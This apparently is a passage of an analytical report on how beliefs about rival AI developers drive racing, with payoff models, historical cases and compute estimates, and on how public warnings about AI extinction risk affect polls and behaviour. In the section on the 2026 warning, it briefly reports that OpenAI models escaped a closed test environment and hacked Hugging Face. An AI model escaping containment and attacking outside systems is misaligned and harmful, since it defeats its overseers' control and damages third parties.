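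In August 2024 South Korean journalists and students exposed Telegram groups in which people swapped fake sexual images of classmates, teachers and relatives, often sorted by school. The national support centre for victims handled 1,384 cases involving fake or edited images that year, up from 423 in 2023. Publicity must explain some of the increase, because it encouraged more victims to come forward. About four in five of the suspects police caught that year were teenagers, the group whose behaviour the court official had treated as ordinary mischief.

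That September the Assembly made it a crime to possess or watch such images, with up to three years in prison, and removed the need to prove an intention to share them. A stricter law in 2020 would not have prevented all of the harm, because people who expected Telegram to hide their identities shared the images even though that was already illegal. But making these changes in 2020 would have taken little extra work, because the Assembly was already rewriting that part of the law.

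## Beliefs about a rival's AI

How cautious a government or company can be without falling behind depends partly on what its competitors are doing, which it can rarely see clearly. If it believes a competitor is ahead, it may skip safety tests or release a system early, and it takes those risks even if the belief is wrong.

The competition that worries people most is over *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to reach AGI first. A country that races avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. The paper, which opposes racing, finds that the case for it usually rests on four assumptions, including that somebody else is racing or is likely to.

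### When caution stops paying

Suppose two companies, North and South, each have a new model. Each can spend a year testing it or skip the tests and try to release first. North's payoffs are below, and South's are the mirror image.

| | South is cautious | South races |
|---|---|---|
| North is cautious | 10 | 0 |
| North races | 8 | 4 |

Both companies do best if both are cautious. Let *q* be the chance that South races. Racing is better for North when

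8(1 − *q*) + 4*q* > 10(1 − *q*),

which means whenever *q* is above one third. If North puts the chance at 40%, it expects 6.4 from racing and 6 from caution, so it races. If South had in fact planned to be cautious, North loses 2 by its mistake and South loses 10. If South finds out in time and races as well, both end up with 4. North's managers would then see South racing and conclude that they had been right all along, as Merton warned. South may even race without suspecting North of anything, because it thinks that North suspects South.

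North also has to believe that South could win. If South were years behind, North might get 9 from caution and 7 from racing even when South raced, so caution would be better at any value of *q*. But if coming second were a catastrophe, worth −20 instead of 0, North should race whenever *q* was above about 8%. People who dread losing therefore need very little evidence that a rival is racing before they race too.

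Real companies reason about safety this way. *The AI Race*, an essay critical of the racing metaphor, quotes Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, on why the company dropped a unilateral commitment. He questioned whether such commitments made sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic's competitors were releasing strong models, so the belief may have been correct.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker result than the table. In its model, players race however large the possible catastrophe is. The reasoning depends on a player being sure that the rival will go ahead anyway. In that case, if a disaster would hit everyone no matter who caused it, holding back makes the player no safer.

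### Racing to the precipice

Companies can also choose how cautious to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that each have a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and pick a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is *c* − *s*, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds. Here *e* is enmity, and at *e* = 1 a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

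The researchers looked for the equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level, under three assumptions about what the teams know. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity *e* | Maximum capability μ | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
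| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Ignorance is the safest condition in every row, even though teams in it don't know their own ability, because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble. When everyone knows everything, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and has safety level *s*. The second team can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, for a payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*), so the leader is secure only if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. At *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of 30%, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. A leader ahead by 1 or more can be completely safe without being overtaken.

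More teams and more enmity usually increase the risk too. The result about information is more surprising, but it depends on the strong assumptions that the winner takes everything, that every unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, and that the teams cannot make agreements or check on each other. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out another assumption, that a disaster hits all firms equally. A firm that expected to survive a disaster caused by a reckless rival would have less reason to stop that rival from winning.

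For belief-driven harm, the model's most important assumption is that whatever the teams know about their rivals is true. But the same formula shows what a mistake could do. If a team that is ahead by 1.1 believes its lead is only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 10% when it could have chosen 100%. The chance of disaster then rises from zero to 90% without any action by the rival.

### AI that only seems able to find missiles

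Nuclear deterrence may be especially sensitive to mistaken beliefs about AI. States with nuclear weapons put some of them on submarines and trucks so that enough will survive a surprise attack to hit back. An AI system that could find those weapons would make a surprise attack more tempting. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018) argues that such a system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing".

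Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers. If its leaders think an enemy could find and destroy 90% of them, they expect ten to survive, which is probably enough to deter an attack. If they think the figure is 99%, they expect only one to survive. They might then plan to launch as soon as their radar shows incoming missiles, even if the enemy's software could actually find only half the launchers. A faulty radar could then start a war. Geist and Lohn add that a system that almost works could be more dangerous than one that does, since it would alarm the adversary and might still fail if used.

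Geist and Lohn's evidence comes mostly from three workshops that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, held in 2017. At one of them, a group made up mainly of nuclear experts concluded that AI could track launchers, while a group that included a prominent AI researcher thought states could fool the software. If specialists disagree, a worried general is unlikely to assume that launchers can stay hidden. Geist and Lohn also report that Russia was returning to large missiles in fixed silos, which it would have to launch during an attack or lose. But Russian planners were also worried about American missile defences and accurate conventional weapons, so worry about AI explains only part of that decision.

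The workshops date from 2017, and some capabilities that people only believed AI had then may since have become real. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), experts still debate whether AGI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive abilities into more hands.

### The missile gap

The best-documented case of fear about a rival's technology has nothing to do with AI. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. By the late 1950s, leading American experts were convinced that the Soviets were ahead in intercontinental missiles and might use them for blackmail or a surprise attack, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts from a memoir by Daniel Ellsberg, who advised the government on nuclear planning. The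 estimates for 1961 were far too high:

| Source | Soviet intercontinental missiles |
|---|---|
| US intelligence in August 1958, on what the Soviets could have by 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| US intelligence, June 1961 | 50 to 100 |
| The general in charge of US nuclear bombers and missiles, August 1961, according to Ellsberg | about 1,000 |
| US intelligence, September 1961 | 10 to 25 |
| Number actually ready, September 1961 | 4 |

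The United States then had about 40, so there was a gap, but in its own favour.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. President Eisenhower doubted the gap because American spy planes had not found the missiles, but he could not say so without revealing the flights. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960 and expanded the missile programme after he won. The United States eventually built 1,000 missiles of one type alone, the Minuteman. The false belief cannot explain all of them, because the government settled on that number after satellite photographs had corrected the estimates. By then the air force and its supporters in Congress were asking for more.

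### The language of a race

Kennedy's campaign shows how useful a race can be to people with other goals. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) argue that talk of an AI race is hazardous apart from the dangers of an actual race. Such talk can encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governments to neglect oversight, and it can make conflict more likely. They suggest describing AI in ways that encourage collaboration. Talk of a race raises each side's estimate of *q* in the payoff table without any new evidence about the other side. A collection of essays from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) also warns that the framing can become self-fulfilling, whether or not it is accurate.

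In July 2025 the Trump administration made the race framing official by publishing an AI plan titled "Winning the AI Race". Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* argues that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China had gone further than the plan, recommending a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, to reach artificial general intelligence first. The commission presented little evidence that China was running such a programme.

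Companies have promoted the story too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes newspaper advertisements, industry papers and testimony to Congress, and quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who called a Chinese victory "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. A company that wants fewer rules gains from this belief even if it is false. But the article draws on research that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his earlier argument. Nobody has measured how much talk of a race changes what developers do. Ordinary commercial competition might lead them to cut the same corners even if nobody mentioned China.

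### The DeepSeek shock

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and run. A week later, shares in Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, fell by 17%. Nvidia lost about $589 billion in market value, at the time the largest one-day loss for any company in American history. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call.

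China had not overtaken the United States. According to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), a publicly available American model had reached R1's score 130 days before R1 came out. But *How far behind are open models?*, which combined results from 17 tests, found that the gap was narrowest around that time.

Investors were more alarmed by the cost. They had heard that DeepSeek had trained its model for about $5.6 million, which suggested that the industry would need far fewer chips. But that figure was for the final training run of an earlier model, V3, and left out research and failed experiments. DeepSeek had published it a month before the crash on January 27, and what had changed since then was mostly how many people were paying attention. Nvidia's shares set a new record in June, but that does not prove that selling in January was foolish, since cheaper AI could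 have reduced demand for chips. Investors who took the figure for the total cost of developing the model could have avoided this mistake by reading DeepSeek's own report.

R1's effect on policy is harder to judge. Within days, a senator introduced a bill to cut off nearly all American cooperation with China on AI. Taiwan and Australia removed DeepSeek's software from government devices because they were worried about where users' data would go, a concern that would have applied to a much worse model too. The Trump administration had already ordered its officials to clear away obstacles to American AI on January 23, before the market fell. DeepSeek did not create that policy, but it gave supporters a good argument for it.

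### How far behind China is

By December 2026 there were much better measurements, at least of models that the public can use. Raschka found that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was 93 days behind the leading American models on December 3. It had been 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. This kind of measure grows by a day every day until the next release, so measurements taken a few weeks apart can be quite different.

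Other measures show a wider gap. On an index that combines many tests, the research group Epoch AI found that the best downloadable models had been four months behind on average since January. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts them six to seven months behind in cyber skills. The study of 17 tests found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on. All these figures compare downloadable models with closed ones, which only roughly corresponds to comparing China with America. They also exclude models that the laboratories have not released.

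Estimates of computing power vary even more, because researchers count different things. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes work that uses customs records to estimate where AI chips end up. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) compares the output of the leading chip designers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images to compare two very large sites. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts data centres of every kind.

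| Measure | China | United States | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power since 2022 | about 10% | 72% | 14% |
| Computing power of chips made in 2026 | Huawei | Nvidia, about 25 times as much | 4% |
| One very large AI data centre | Horinger | Colossus 2 | 7% |
| Electrical capacity of all data centres | over 24 gigawatts | 56 gigawatts | 43% |

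Someone could cite the last row to alarm Congress or the second to reassure it. The last row is a poor measure of AI because it includes buildings that store photographs and run shops' websites. The third row slightly exaggerates the American lead, because Horinger is not China's largest site. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) describes a site with about one and a half times Horinger's AI computing power, which would be roughly 11% of Colossus 2's.

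Smuggling adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total, but the number could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the rest of the estimate is right, China had the equivalent of 1.6 million to 2.9 million H100s in all.

Officials' and executives' statements about models are often close to these measurements. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, said in June 2025 that China was perhaps three to six months behind. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber abilities. Barry's figure of six to seven months, published in October, falls within Amodei's range. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) contrasts Amodei's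 estimate with the strong model that the Chinese company Moonshot released ten weeks after he gave it, implying that he was wrong, but a model can be close to the best in general and further behind in cyber.

The claim that China is racing to AGI has weaker support than the claim that it is close behind. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution said that Chinese policymakers' goal was to use AI as a tool for other ends, not to build AGI (Chan 2026). Ó hÉigeartaigh takes the same view in *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*. However, a Chinese company could race without its government planning to, and DeepSeek has said that it wants to build AGI.

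### When the rival really is close

Some races are real, and underrating a rival can do as much harm as overrating one. In July 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in the middle of 1953, but the Soviets tested one in August 1949. The Manhattan Project began largely from fear of a German bomb. Germany had no serious programme to build one after 1942, but nobody in America could know that in 1941, and losing such a race to Hitler would have been so terrible that even a small chance of a German bomb justified a large effort. The decision to carry on at full speed after late 1944 is harder to defend, because American investigators had found that the German project had made little progress towards a bomb, although by then the war with Japan supplied another reason.

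In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) warn against complacency. They rate China as level with America and its allies in AI models, ahead in energy and dominant in raw materials, but far behind in chips. The Council on Foreign Relations thinks America's lead in chips is large but that America could easily lose it by selling chips to China. Selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. A government that believed its lead was permanent might allow such a sale.

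None of this means that every safety rule must give way. An article in Lawfare accepts that American superiority in AI is somewhat beneficial, but argues that a benefit of this size should be weighed against costs like any other. A safety test that takes three weeks uses up less than a quarter of a 93-day lead. A government could reasonably accept that for a test that often catches serious faults, and refuse it for one that almost never does. (Whether warnings about AI's dangers also attract new competitors is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

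### Would verified information help?

If false beliefs about rivals are dangerous, accurate information ought to make everyone safer. The model by Armstrong and colleagues suggests that this depends on what the information reveals. Take two teams with enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|
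| 1.2 and 0.1 | 40% | 0% |
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |

In the first row, the leader learns that it has plenty of time. In the second, two strong teams that would otherwise have been careful learn that they are almost level. By this reasoning, publishing the size of the gap in computing power should calm American developers, while publishing the size of the gap in models may make them hurry.

The side that is behind may try to catch up once its weakness is exposed. In October 1961 the US government announced that it had many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. The announcement ended Americans' belief in a missile gap, but it also exposed Khrushchev's bluff. The following year he secretly sent missiles to Cuba, and many historians think he was partly trying to make up for Soviet weakness. He also wanted to protect Cuba from an invasion, so the announcement was at most one of his reasons.

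Information about what a rival is doing seems more useful than information about how capable it is. In the game between North and South, proof that South is testing its model would lower *q* towards zero, and North would be better off testing too. Proof that South is racing would make North race, but racing would then be the right choice. Verification also makes agreements possible, a benefit that the model by Armstrong and colleagues leaves out. The United States and the Soviet Union were able to limit their missiles from 1972 partly because each could count the other's from space.

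AI is harder to count than weapons. The Perry World House papers describe traditional arms control as poorly suited to AGI, and most participants in RAND's third workshop doubted that arms control for AI was feasible. Several AI researchers at the second workshop suggested controlling hardware instead, because only a few factories make the necessary chips. Satellite images can already show large data centres and the cooling equipment on their roofs, but not whether the engineers inside have finished their safety tests. A rival would be most reassured by knowing that they had, which it could learn only through inspectors or some technical means of checking.

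## What risk warnings do to public belief and behaviour

Most people can't test what AI might do in ten years, so they depend on warnings from the people who build it. The most widely seen warning so far came on September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on the early training of models there and at OpenAI. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that their own staff believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left two months before his shares in Anthropic would have become his.

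Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI's behaviour in line with human intentions, publicly agreed with Coxon. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling AI far more capable than people (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger's estimate covered the period to 2036, while Coxon had mentioned 2030 without giving a probability. A reader who saw both posts could easily combine them into "10% by 2030", which neither man wrote.

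Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the reaction an "online panic". In Quarantelli's sense it was not one, because people mostly read, shared and argued. But the audience was enormous. Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*. A very similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in its first 48 hours. (X counts a view each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people was smaller.)

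*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) attributes the attention Coxon's warning received to a change in the public rather than to the argument, which Geoffrey Hinton and others had made since 2023. Opposition to data centres had become a majority view in February and March 2026, and over the summer people had learned that OpenAI models had escaped a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Chance may also have helped the warning spread. In an *availability cascade*, a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it more. This can happen with a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is no evidence about whether Coxon was right.

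### Polls before and after

Testing whether the warnings changed people's beliefs would require a poll with the same question shortly before and shortly after them. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. In results published on September 30, 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The figure was 55% in March, up 11 points from the previous April, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). The large rise therefore came before the warnings, and no rise followed them. However, the question is about daily life, and someone who fears that AI will eventually cause extinction can still expect it to be useful day to day.

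Other pollsters have repeated questions over longer periods. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026 about extinction. When YouGov (2025) asked Americans which words described their feelings about advances in AI, 47% chose "concerned", and YouGov (2026) got the same figure a year later. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* tracked anger about AI.

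| Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals | 42% (2023) | 61% (2026) |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives | 45% (2023) | 44% (2026) |
| "Concerned" about advances in AI | 47% (March 2025) | 47% (April 2026) |
| Angry about AI | 19% (late 2024) | 30% (August 2026) |

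Only the first row compares two surveys from the same year, one before Coxon's post and one after. The rise among liberals is the most striking change, but it covers three years, and YouGov had already found concern about extinction rising during 2025. Warnings alone also can't easily explain the rise, because conservatives heard about Hinton and Hubinger too and their answers hardly moved. President Trump has promoted AI and dismissed talk of extinction, so people's views of AI may have depended partly on their views of him. By late September 2026, 53% of Democrats but only 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

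Even an ideal pair of polls could miss a real effect. Suppose a pollster had questioned 1,000 people in August and another 1,000 in late September, and concern about extinction had risen from 50% to 53%. Two samples of that size often differ by three points by chance. If concern had already been rising by a point a month for a year, about one of the three points would have come without Coxon.

### Questions that only sound alike

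Comparing polls with different wording is more misleading still. Each of these results is about AI, or technology, and the end of humanity:

| Question | Date | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity? | October 2025 | 53% |
| Are you concerned that a technology will end the human race? | early 2026 | 41% |
| Is there at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity? | September 13–15, 2026 | 63% |
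| Are you concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival? | September 2026 | 73% |

The first figure comes from a Yahoo survey of 1,770 adults described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), and the second from YouGov. The third comes from a Politico poll reported in The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the last from Quinnipiac.

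Being concerned about extinction is different from thinking it likely. A person who puts the chance at 5% can truthfully say that she is concerned about it and that it isn't likely. The 20-point difference between the first and last rows therefore doesn't establish that fear of extinction rose that much in a year. Results also depend on which answers are counted. In the Politico poll, 17% thought the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which adds up to 63%, or 37% without the moderate group. A poll of voters by The Argument in May and June 2026 found that only about a quarter thought extinction likely, half the share in the Yahoo survey.

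Smaller changes to a questionnaire may matter less. Critics complained that the questions YouGov asked before its question about extinction had primed people to worry. YouGov changed those earlier questions in 2023 and got much the same result.

The answers don't match the warnings well. Hubinger's estimate was "greater than 10 percent", and Hinton's is between 10% and 20%. A few well-known researchers think extinction is nearly certain if companies build superhuman AI with current methods, but most of those who warn about it do not. If the 17% of Americans who chose "almost certain" meant it literally, they hold a much stronger belief than Hubinger does. Many probably didn't, since people who were sure that everyone would die would be unlikely to keep saving for retirement.

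Axios suggests one way the estimate gets distorted. Inside a laboratory, 10% can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something without precedent, but nobody would board a plane whose maker gave it a 10% chance of crashing. Outsiders who take the figure literally have a point, because a 10% chance of killing everyone would be intolerable however it was estimated. Knowing that the figure expresses great uncertainty mainly affects how easily new evidence should change it.

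### Experiments with messages

An experiment avoids the problem of timing because the researchers decide who reads what. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave American adults seven or eight pages of ordinary journalistic and explanatory writing about AI. Some read a version that described the systems in human terms, with models that "think" and "make decisions". Others read the same facts in plainer language that described patterns and mechanisms. A fifth group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

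All participants answered questions before and after reading, such as whether humans might lose control of AI and whether safety testing works. Among the 718 people in the first four groups, human-sounding language had little or no effect. The articles about catastrophe shifted readers' views substantially, and those readers also described AI in more human terms afterwards. A warning can therefore change opinions within an hour, but the experiment ended after the reading session, so it doesn't show whether the change lasts. People who read about catastrophe between two questionnaires on AI could also guess what the researchers were looking for, which may have affected their answers.

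Descriptions of AI that don't mention danger can also affect behaviour. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 470 people to watch either no video or a video of under five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. People who saw the companion video believed more strongly that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A follow-up with 604 people nine months later found the same effect. Participants in the follow-up also looked up facts with a model's help, and those who had seen the machine video were less likely to rely on self-contradictory answers.

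Human terms mattered in the videos but not in the articles, apparently because people respond more to claims than to choice of verbs. Hou and colleagues changed only the wording of the articles, while the companion video made a different claim about what language models are. For reducing overreliance, a short explanation of how a model produces text looks more useful than a frightening one, though Chen and colleagues describe the effects on reliance as nuanced and measured them only in a set task.

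A third kind of test compared reasons for worrying. For *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the research firm Engagious ran focus groups in which liberals and conservatives reacted to messages as they heard them. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, participants instead heard how OpenAI's model had broken into Hugging Face. Most had not known about the break-in, and many were horrified. This message was much more persuasive than the July one.

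The firm had also rewritten other parts of the script, had not assigned people to versions at random, and published no figures, so its result is only suggestive. It is plausible, though. An executive's fear is evidence only to people who trust the executive, and in a Quinnipiac poll 74% of Americans said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Other people can investigate an incident for themselves, although one vivid incident can be a poor guide to how often such things happen.

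### Whether extinction distracts from present harms

Critics often argue that extinction warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as unfair decisions, fraud and lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this *distraction hypothesis* in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025). In three experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about the immediate harms, which already worried them more.

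Polls fit this result. Three weeks after Coxon's post, 52% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Travis M. compared 16 worries about AI for the website Clearer Thinking and found that misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest.

The experiments are good evidence that risk warnings do not distract individuals from other worries about AI, at least after a few headlines. They do not settle whether the warnings distract institutions. A person can add a new worry without giving up an old one, but a parliamentary committee has limited time, so hearings on superintelligence can leave less of it for benefit fraud software. Testing for this would mean counting hearings, budgets and newspaper pages, which also respond to many other pressures.

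### Fear and something to do about it

Psychologists were studying warnings long before people became afraid of AI. A *fear appeal* is a message meant to change behaviour by describing a threat. The best-known theory of how fear appeals work is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. In this model, people first judge how bad the threat would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they then judge whether anything would help and whether they could do it themselves. *Efficacy information* is the part of a warning that addresses this second judgement.

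| | Nothing seems to help | A useful step seems possible |
|---|---|---|
| Threat seems small | ignore the message | mostly ignore it |
| Threat seems large | control the fear: avoid the subject, deny it, resent the messenger | control the danger: take the step |

A smoker who reads that cigarettes cause cancer and that a nearby clinic can help her quit may book an appointment. If she believes she can't quit, she is more likely to stop reading, because not thinking about cancer is the only relief she can get.

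By this account, Coxon's post warned of a danger but gave most readers almost no efficacy information. Forlini complains that it offered the public no law to support, no project to oppose and no documents, and was therefore more likely to create anxiety than change. When a friend of hers, an arts reporter, asked what to do about the impending apocalypse, Forlini found no answer in the post. Coxon appealed mainly to other researchers, urging them to call for different conditions instead of putting their heads down. Those few thousand people could act on the post, and within days several Anthropic researchers had spoken up in support.

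The evidence for the theory is mixed. *Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, is the largest analysis of such experiments, combining 248 samples with more than 27,000 people in total. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the desired direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This is a modest effect: a randomly chosen person who had seen the appeal would show more of the desired response than a randomly chosen person who had not about 58% of the time. Appeals worked better when they included efficacy information and when they asked for a single action rather than a lasting habit. But they still helped somewhat without efficacy information, and the analysis found no conditions in which they backfired, contrary to Witte's model.

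A 2013 analysis by Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues supports Witte more strongly. It included only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and very few qualified. In these experiments, a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. The disagreement is partly about whether to count intentions as well as behaviour, since it is easier to intend to give up smoking than to do it.

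Both analyses also rely mainly on health messages, which concern actions that protect the person who takes them. People can't protect themselves from extinction individually. A worried citizen can write to a legislator, but the letter helps only if many others write and the legislature then passes a law that works. Climate change is a closer comparison. In 2024 Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues reported tests of eleven kinds of climate message on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Gloomy facts designed to provoke negative emotions increased information sharing on social media the most, by about 12 points. None of the messages increased the amount of tedious work people did to have trees planted, and several reduced it. If the same is true of AI, a frightening post can reach 150 million screens and still lead people to do very little.

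Continuing to use AI is not a sign of avoidance, however. SmarterArticles calls it odd that people describe AI as a danger to the species and then ask a chatbot to summarise a document, but one person who gave up chatbots would lose the convenience without measurably lowering the risk of extinction. In the Rutgers survey, 48% of daily users said AI worried them, almost the same share as in the whole population. Switching off the news or refusing to discuss the subject would be better signs of avoidance, but the polls didn't cover either.

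### Distress and fatalism

Worry about AI is common, but studies have established little about how much of it amounts to suffering, or how much of that suffering comes from warnings. A widely cited 2024 survey by Alkhalifah and colleagues in *Frontiers in Psychiatry* found that 96% of 300 people in Saudi Arabia had a fear of death connected with AI. The survey had no comparison group, and a figure that high reflects how readily people agree with questionnaire statements more than it reflects their state of mind. YouGov's unchanged 47% is useful evidence against claims that dread is spreading, though it dates from before September. The rise in anger that Rutgers measured is large, but electricity bills or lost jobs may have caused it rather than warnings.

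To show that warnings cause distress, researchers would have to track the same people's anxiety and sleep through a wave of publicity and compare those who saw a lot of it with those who saw little. Even that comparison could mislead, because anxious people look for frightening news. The distress may still be real. If one reader in a thousand lost a few nights' sleep, an audience of tens of millions would include tens of thousands of people harmed in this way, and an opinion poll would not detect them.

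*Fatalism* here means believing that nothing anyone does will make a difference. Warnings probably haven't made most people fatalistic, since most want more rules for AI. There is better evidence that people doubt whether the rules will work. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports little confidence in either party to manage AI, and some of the liberals in the Engagious groups expected companies to flout regulations or government to bungle them. One asked who was "regulating the regulators". In Witte's terms, these people accept the threat but doubt the remedy, a combination that leads to avoidance in her model. The results of one of the experiments on expected job losses are consistent with this.

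### Violence

The clearest case linking violence to fear of AI is an attack on Sam Altman's home in San Francisco in April 2026. Federal prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man from Texas, who they say threw a petrol bomb at the house and then went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. According to the prosecutors' complaint, the man was carrying a document that described AI as a threat to humanity and advocated killing the heads of AI companies. His lawyer blamed a mental health crisis.

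If the complaint is accurate, the attack passes the counterfactual test, because the man would have had no such reason to go there if he hadn't believed that AI would kill everyone. It doesn't follow that a particular warning caused the attack, or that he would have harmed nobody if he had never heard a warning. The attack also happened five months before Coxon's post.

The Zizians, a small group with roots in online communities that discuss AI risk, are a weaker case. Journalists have connected them with several killings, but the charges prosecutors brought in 2025, over a shooting during a traffic stop in Vermont and the death of a landlord in California, did not depend on anyone's beliefs about AI.

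Surveys and experiments can't rule out that a warning moves a very small share of people to violence. Suppose a warning reaches 50 million people and one in ten million becomes violent as a result. That would produce five attackers, and an experiment with 1,000 participants would almost certainly include none of them. Courts are better able to identify such effects in individual cases, but their records can't show how many people the warning persuaded to write to a legislator instead. The same possibility exists for every alarming public message, including true ones about climate change or corrupt officials, so it is a reason to word warnings carefully but doesn't prove that a warning was wrong to give.

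### Support for safety rules

The main benefit people claim for the warnings is public support for making AI safer, and that support is very high. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is stronger evidence of support than general approval of safety. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority.

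The warnings may have caused little of this, because support for regulating AI was already so broad that they could add few new supporters. In August, before Coxon resigned, 59% of Americans in the Rutgers survey already wanted strict regulation of AI because of its risks, while 25% preferred minimal regulation. Participants in the first Engagious groups supported six specific policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

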